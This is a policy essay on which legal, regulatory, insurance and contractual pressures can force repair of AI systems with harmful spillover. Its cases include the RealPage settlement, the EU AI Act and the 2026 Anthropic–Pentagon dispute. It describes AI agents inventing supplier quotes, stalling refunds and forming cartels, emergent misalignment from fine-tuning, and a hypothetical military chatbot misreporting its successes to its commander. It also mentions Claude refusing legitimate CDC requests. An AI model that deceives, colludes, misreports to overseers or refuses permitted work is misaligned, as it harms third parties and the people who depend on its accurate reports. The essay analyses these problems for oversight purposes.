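RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords every day. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said the software used confidential data from competing landlords, which let landlords compete less and raise rents. Landlords bought the software, and the tenants who paid the resulting rents were third parties. Landlords did not have to follow the recommendations.

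The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a proposed settlement on November 24, 2025, subject to a judge's approval. Real Estate News (2025) lists the main terms. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' nonpublic information to set rents and stop running surveys to collect it. It would also have to remove or redesign features that limit price decreases. It couldn't train its models on data from active leases or build models for areas smaller than a state. Mondaq adds that any nonpublic data used in training would have to be at least 12 months old.

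These terms change how the software works. A model trained on year-old data from a whole state is much less useful for helping two landlords raise rents together than one that can use this week's rents from the building across the street. The Justice Department could restrict the data that made coordination possible, so it did not have to find the part of the model responsible. A court-approved monitor will check compliance, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and RealPage has to help the government in its case against property managers that used the software.

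The RealPage settlement is the clearest example of an authority forcing a company to weaken the behavior its customers paid for. Newsday reports that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, so the settlement is a weak deterrent. A company that expects only an order to stop can keep what the product earns before the order arrives, which gives it little reason to repair the product early. However, RealPage still faced lawsuits by state attorneys general and a class action in Tennessee, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*.

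*Closing Costs* (Fisher, 2026), a critique from the American Antitrust Institute, calls the aims of the DOJ's settlement with RealPage right in theory. *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* (Albertson, Ensign and colleagues) suggests that the terms may show other companies the limits of acceptable conduct, although the settlement binds only RealPage.

### The limits of competition law

US competition law mainly targets agreements between competitors and abuses by companies with great market power. A landlord acting alone may use software to find the highest rent that tenants will pay. Similarly, a competition authority would have no obvious case against an agent that invents a quote for one manufacturer. It could act if the software company pooled confidential offers from many manufacturers and used them to hold down what every supplier earned.

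It is easier to take legal action against price-fixing by the agents themselves. The Claude models that formed cartels in simulated vending businesses often did so in writing, and a real company would struggle to deny an agreement that its agent had made by email. But an order against price-fixing would not cover the same agent's lies to suppliers or its unpaid refunds.

Some states have gone further than federal law. Since January 2026, California has banned using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm, meaning software that two or more companies use and that draws on competitors' data, as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The law also forbids coercing anyone into accepting the recommended price or terms, and it applies to every industry. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but applies to both landlords and companies that license the software.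 RealPage sued to block it on free-speech grounds. Both laws address coordination, so neither would require a company to fix a model that had become dishonest in general.

### Consumer protection and orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a broader mandate. It can act against deceptive practices and against unfair ones, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. An agent that stalls refunds until customers give up could meet either test. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers too, but usually when they were buying something, so a small supplier deceived by a large customer is a less familiar case.

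The FTC's strongest remedy is an order to delete a model. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, and ordered the company to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them. Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

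Deleting a model removes all of the spillover but also all of the useful behavior, so the threat of deletion could persuade a deployer to accept a milder repair. The precedents for ordering deletion rest largely on how companies obtained or used personal data. The purchasing agent learned from rewards in negotiations, so there may be no unlawfully collected data to justify deleting it. Rite Aid is the closer precedent because the harm came partly from the system's mistakes. A deletion order leaves a company free to train a replacement, unless the order also bans using such a system.

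The agency has become more cautious about acting against AI tools. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce fake customer reviews, saying that the complaint had not met the legal standard and that the order burdened innovation. The software company could use the same reasoning to argue that the manufacturer using its agent is responsible for any deception. That argument would be weaker if the software company had rewarded the deception in training.

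### State AI laws and federal preemption

Other state laws deal with AI directly, but most target particular harms. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or deploying AI that intentionally encourages self-harm, violence or crime. The state attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. This notice can force a repair directly, but it also lets a company wait until it receives one before doing anything. California's law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it focuses on catastrophic harm rather than smaller harms such as a stalled refund.

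Federal law could preempt, or override, some of these state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In an executive order that December, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to override many of them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the law remains enforceable unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

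The order also opposes state laws that would make models alter truthful outputs, but a rule against inventing quotes would not do that. General laws against fraud and price-fixing are less open to challenge than laws written for AI, so a supplier's basic protections depend less on the outcome than the newer state rules do.

### The EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, a software company that sells a purchasing agent under its own name is a provider, and the manufacturer that uses the agent is a deployer.

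The Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. The decision must also cause, or be likely to cause, someone significant harm. An authority does not have to prove that the company intended this effect. A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation.

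An invented quote is deceptive and can change a supplier's decision, but a slightly worse price is probably not significant harm. A small supplier driven close to bankruptcy would have a stronger case. The ban could therefore cover the worst results of hard bargaining and spillover but leave out many minor deceptions.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring a repair. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks those rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Whether this duty applies depends on the system's use.

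| Use | High-risk under the Act? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with supplier companies | No | – |
| Answering customers' refund requests | No | – |
| Deciding terms for employees or freelancers | Probably | December 2, 2027 |
| Influencing how people vote | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine | Often | August 2, 2028 |

The dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment that postponed the duties. The original Act would have applied most of them from August 2026, and the persuasion chatbot would already have been subject to them. Systems sold before the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A company might therefore hesitate to make a major repair for fear of bringing its product under the new rules.

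Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can investigate an AI system that appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If they find that it breaks the Act, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. They can also order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. This power comes closest to covering aggressive or deceptive behavior that has spread widely, because it doesn't require a specific violation. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not cover an agent that only bargains with suppliers.

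Fine-tuning can also shift responsibility. A company that adapts a general-purpose model for a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but the duties for the model itself usually stay with the original developer. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, the company takes on those duties only if its modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a few thousand examples, which takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, was enough to cause emergent misalignment. A company can therefore change a model's character broadly and remain far below the threshold.

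The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That would be an extreme response to one customer's fine-tuning, because it would affect all the model's other users. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

### Courts and compensation

A supplier that learns a competitor's quote was invented can sue for fraud. The supplier would usually have to show that the statement was false, that the other side knew this or was reckless about it, and that relying on it lost the supplier money. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had obtained a higher rent by inventing a rival offer. US courts are usually more tolerant of negotiators who bluff about their own limits. It would therefore be harder to sue over the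 claim made by the trained buyer in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which had $56 and said it could pay only $30, than over a competitor's price invented by an agent.

Courts can order the disclosure of training records and internal messages, which could reveal conduct that a supplier would never otherwise see. But the supplier needs enough evidence to bring the case and a loss large enough to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Courts also tend to address the specific wrong in the case. A court might compensate the supplier for its loss, or forbid false statements about rival bids, without examining how the same agent treats customers and freelancers.

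The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier. It covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product can be liable as its manufacturer. Companies can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update, which gives them a reason to repair products they have already sold.

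The directive covers some kinds of spillover well. Models with emergent misalignment have given dangerous medical advice, and a person injured by following it could claim whether or not anyone had foreseen the problem. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, lost data and the losses that follow from them. A supplier's lower margin or a customer's missing refund doesn't qualify on its own. Victims of deception who lose only money still have to rely on contract, fraud and consumer law.

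### The developer's power to cut off a customer

A developer that provides a model through an online service can act without proving that a customer broke the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid fraudulent uses of their models and reserve the right to suspend customers. A developer can refuse a training job, as OpenAI did when El and Zou tried to train a model on campaign speeches. It can also suspend the finished product or retire the model it runs on.

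A developer can quickly cut a deployer's access to its model. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a programming tools company, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude. The reason was commercial, since OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. The case shows how much a deployer can depend on a developer, but not that a developer would use the same power to protect a third party.

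This power can cover broad spillover because a contract can forbid conduct that no law forbids. The developer is also well placed to find the problem. It holds the training examples, may be able to inspect the conversations, and can look inside the model for signs such as the toxic persona feature. But privacy agreements with business customers can limit what it reads, and it would rather keep a customer that buys a lot of computing time. The software company may also be able to move to another developer and take its training data with it.

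None of this works well for open-weight models. Once the software company has downloaded one, it runs the model on its own computers, and the developer can't see the conversations, block a request or switch the model off. Some developers attach rules to their licenses, as Meta does for Llama, and could sue a company that broke them. But a developer would first have to find out about the violation, and a lawsuit is much slower than closing an account. Many of the Qwen models used in experiments on emergent misalignment are released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that doesn't restrict how people use them. If a developer later released a safer version, the company could keep using the old one.

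A deployer that wants to avoid this kind of control therefore has a reason to choose open weights. Open weights also give the deployer access to the model's activations, which some repairs need, so it can repair the model more easily even though it is harder to force to do so.

### What insurers can require

An insurer can refuse cover, charge more for it, or make it conditional on tests and repairs, without having to show that the product is illegal. It could ask the software company to run its agent through simulated negotiations, check the agent's reports to the manufacturer, and repeat both tests after every update.

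Insurance also treats spillover differently from the target behavior. Liability policies usually cover accidents and exclude harm that the policyholder intended. The software company may therefore have no cover for the invented quotes it trained its agent to produce, but could have cover if the agent unexpectedly threatens a customer. The insurer then has an interest in removing spillover that might lead to a claim, but much less interest in protecting suppliers from losses it would never have to pay for.

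A company that finds spillover can come under pressure to repair the product when it applies for insurance or renews a policy. If it conceals the fault when the insurer asks about it, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy or refuse a claim. If it reports the fault, the insurer may charge a higher premium or demand a repair.

Some insurers may prefer not to cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect it. Specialist insurers offer cover, but US law doesn't generally require sellers of negotiating software to buy it, and a company with few assets has little reason to buy it voluntarily. A large manufacturer could require insurance in its contract. It would most likely ask for cover against losses from false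 savings reports, because it would bear those losses itself.

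## When the buyer is the state

A government that buys an AI system can also write the rules for it, choose who inspects it and keep the results secret. Suppose a military intelligence unit trains a chatbot to deceive foreign officers online. That deception is the target behavior, and the officers have no regulator to complain to. The unit has a strong reason to repair the chatbot if it starts overstating its successes to its own commander, but loses little if another agency borrows the chatbot and it deceives the country's own citizens. The outside bodies that can press a company to act have much less power over an army or a spy agency.

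### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation and its duty to correct or withdraw a faulty system therefore don't cover the intelligence unit's chatbot.

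The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If the police used the same chatbot, even temporarily, the Act would apply to that use, and the police would have to make sure the system complied. But they might not find the deception, because it could appear only in conversations that resemble the military training data, which the military may keep secret.

### Who can halt a US military system

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department last revised in 2023. Senior officials must review most lethal autonomous weapons before development begins and before the military fields them. They can reject a weapon that lacks adequate testing or doesn't leave commanders enough control. The deputy secretary can waive most of this review if the military need is urgent. Operators must have clear procedures for switching off a weapon's functions. If a system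 changes, the department has to test it again, which adds to the cost of retraining it.

The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it. It also covers only weapons, so it would not apply to a chatbot that deceives foreign officers. Its central requirement is that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

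A draft of the 2027 defense bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026, would put the review process into law. Systems would have to allow intervention or termination and keep records of how they selected targets. The department would have to log failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The committee based its text largely on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require that operators be able to deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior".

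That wording suits spillover because an operator could act on unintended behavior without showing that it broke any rule. But the operator would only need the ability to halt the system, and the decision to do so would stay within the chain of command. The bill's final form was also still undecided in the fall. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards.

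According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 defense act already requires the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and a committee of senior officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI. Both measures leave the Pentagon to examine itself. The Senate draft would assign realistic testing of autonomous systems to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the ones that develop and buy weapons. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

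### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the department showed how it treats a developer that sets conditions, in a dispute over what the military could use Anthropic's Claude models for. The dispute tested how much power a supplier has over a state buyer, though neither side was asking the other to repair a model that had picked up bad behavior.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

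In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

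The department held that elected leaders and their appointees decide, within the law, how the military fights, and that no company should have a veto. It also doubted that it could rely on Anthropic during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

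At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal decision followed on March 3 and was based on a four-page memo by Michael. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

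### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, California | Preliminary ruling for Anthropic |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation |
| August 27 | Federal district court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all claims |
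| September 25 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. The law at issue concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the court found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining claim was that it could not trust the company. The court said the department involved was free to choose another supplier.

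The Washington case involved a 2018 procurement law that is easier to satisfy because it covers manipulation by any person. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

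The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

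Meanwhile, the department turned to other developers. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the agreement's safety measures as "safety theater". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the move away from Claude and the early use of advanced models tuned for the military.

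Anthropic's refusal may have changed who supplies the military more than what the military can do. This suggests that a developer may not be able to force a state buyer to accept a repair, because a buyer with several willing suppliers can replace the one that insists.

### A model its developer cannot reach

The California case also showed how little a developer can do after delivery. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't see the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. A deployed model stays the same until a new one replaces it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise those tests. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its ban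 on surveillance and autonomous warfare, so the ban was only a promise in a contract.

A developer that discovered spillover in such a model could therefore offer a repaired version, but the old one would keep running until the department chose to replace it. The developer would also be unlikely to learn of spillover that appeared only in military use unless the department reported it.

Remote access would make repair faster, but the memo described that access as a threat. From a general's point of view, a developer that can make a model more honest overnight can also make it refuse an order. The department therefore has good reason to deny developers this access, but then nobody outside the government can repair its models without its consent.

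### A test with surveillance-like data

The two uses Anthropic refused also raise the question of whether training a model for surveillance or autonomous action would cause emergent misalignment. A small experiment offers a first hint. It used three training sets, each with 3,000 questions paired with bad answers. Two sets encouraged carelessness about privacy, one mildly and one strongly, with advice such as not bothering with two-factor authentication. The third gave examples of rash action taken without asking anyone.

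They fine-tuned a separate copy of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each set and then asked each copy general questions. GPT-4o again judged the answers, but here an answer counted as misaligned only if it also had little to do with the subject of the training data.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 74.1 |
| Weak privacy erosion | 0.25% | 79.0 |
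| Strong privacy erosion | 11.25% | 55.0 |
| Autonomous action | 0% | 74.3 |

Every rate is a multiple of 0.25%, which suggests about 400 answers per model. If so, 0.25% is a single answer, and the weak privacy data and the autonomy data had no detectable effect, while the strong privacy data clearly had one.

This is weak evidence about real surveillance, because the models learned to give bad advice, not to track people, search intercepted messages or match faces to names. Training on bad advice is already known to cause broad misalignment. The strong privacy data may have had its effect because the advice was more harmful, whatever its subject. A control set with equally harmful advice on another topic would have helped to separate the effect of the harmfulness from the effect of the subject.

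Real surveillance work might also do less damage to a model's character. When an analyst with legal authority asks for a search and the model does it competently and openly, the situation resembles the classroom version of the insecure-code experiment, where misalignment spread much less. The intelligence unit's chatbot is more worrying because its training rewards deception itself.

The result for autonomy is no more conclusive. The examples involved rash behavior in general but no weapons, and the model was far smaller than the ones the Pentagon uses. Larger models tend to show emergent misalignment more consistently, so a rate of zero in this model is weak evidence about the Pentagon's.

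### Less pressure from outside

A company deciding whether to fix an AI system's behavior partly considers how likely it is to be penalized for leaving it alone. A military often faces almost no such risk. US law generally bars negligence claims against the government arising from combat in wartime or for injuries suffered abroad. A foreign officer deceived by the chatbot has no claim.

Secrecy also makes it harder for citizens to challenge the government. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance program because the people who sued couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. Someone an AI system wrongly flags as suspicious faces the same difficulty, and may never learn that software was involved. Even the contracts can be hard to obtain. The Intercept had to sue to get the records of the Pentagon's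 dealings with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic that Biddle (2026) draws on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

Rivalry gives a military another reason not to pause a system for repairs. A company that repairs its product may lose customers, but a military that takes a system out of service may fear losing a battle. It can't easily see whether its opponents have done the same, and no regulator can impose the repair on both sides. The US government is currently pushing for speed. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June the president told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. In the fall, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Officials followed up with a timetable in December, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare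 Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### A military's own reasons for repair

Even with no risk of a penalty, a deployer has reason to repair a system if the spillover would harm it more than the repair would. In a military, a commander who believes a system's false report may send troops into an ambush, and a weapon that ignores an order to stop may kill soldiers on its own side. Armies spend years training people to follow orders and report accurately, including people whose job is to deceive the enemy. An officer who deceives the enemy well but also misleads headquarters is a liability, and so is a chatbot that does the same. A military therefore has a stronger motive to repair such a system than most companies do.

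The Anthropic case offers some evidence that US officials think this way. Michael's memo listed hidden biases and gradual changes in a model's behavior among the dangers of relying on Claude. At a hearing in May, two of the judges treated unpredictability as a military risk in itself. Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

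The government conceded that other models are equally opaque, but the department has kept buying them. The department seems to regard unpredictability as a serious risk that it is willing to take. It may also have raised unpredictability mainly to justify dropping a supplier it had quarreled with.

The larger weakness in this motive is that it covers only harm to the military. Commanders want a model that obeys them and tells them the truth, but such a model could still deceive foreign civilians or treat innocent citizens as suspects. If the intelligence unit repaired its chatbot so that it was honest only toward headquarters, the unit would have met its own needs without making anyone outside the military safer.

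Even harm to the military may go unreported, because the officers who run a program want it to succeed, and a finding that the system misleads its users could end the program. The soldiers who would suffer from a false report by the system usually serve under someone else. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes a July order that created a single manager for the Pentagon's unmanned systems. The order gives that manager the authority to demand a repair, but also a personal stake in fielding the systems on time.

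### What legislatures, inspectors, courts and suppliers can do

Congress has the most power, because it can refuse to pay for a system until the military has tested it. To catch the most important spillover, it could require tests in simulated missions that check whether what the system tells its own operators matches what actually happened. The incident log in the Senate draft would also help, particularly if it recorded harm to civilians too. However, the Arms Control Association finds the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than several other Democratic proposals.

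Requiring the military to inform Congress achieves less. The law behind the California case required Hegseth to explain the designation to congressional committees. His letters did not describe what milder measures the department had considered, although the law allows a designation only if such measures are not reasonably available.

The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified programs that the public can't see and recommend changes, but can't order a repair. The defense secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds, though Congress has to be told. The testing office is better placed to find spillover because it can run the system under realistic conditions. Its findings are more useful if it has the staff to test each new version, so the proposed budget cut matters.

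Courts are better at protecting AI suppliers than at getting their systems corrected. The California ruling means that a developer may have a remedy if the government punishes it for warning the public about a model. Judges are far less willing to tell a military which software to use. The Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, objecting to "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a conflict (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). Lawsuits also make documents public, and without this one people would know much less about who tests military models and who can change them.

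A supplier has the most influence before delivery. It can decline to train a model for deception, or use one of the methods that limit spillover during training. It can also ask for contract terms that require the military to report misbehavior and test repaired versions promptly. The department might accept such terms more readily than limits on use, since they would make the system more dependable without restricting any operation. In 2025, Anthropic and the government worked together to fix Claude's refusals of some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but in that case the model's behavior was hindering the government's own work.

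Liability law gives suppliers another reason to disclose spillover. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any danger that it knew about and the government did not. A developer that found spillover and didn't report it could lose that protection, though one that never looked for spillover would have nothing to disclose.
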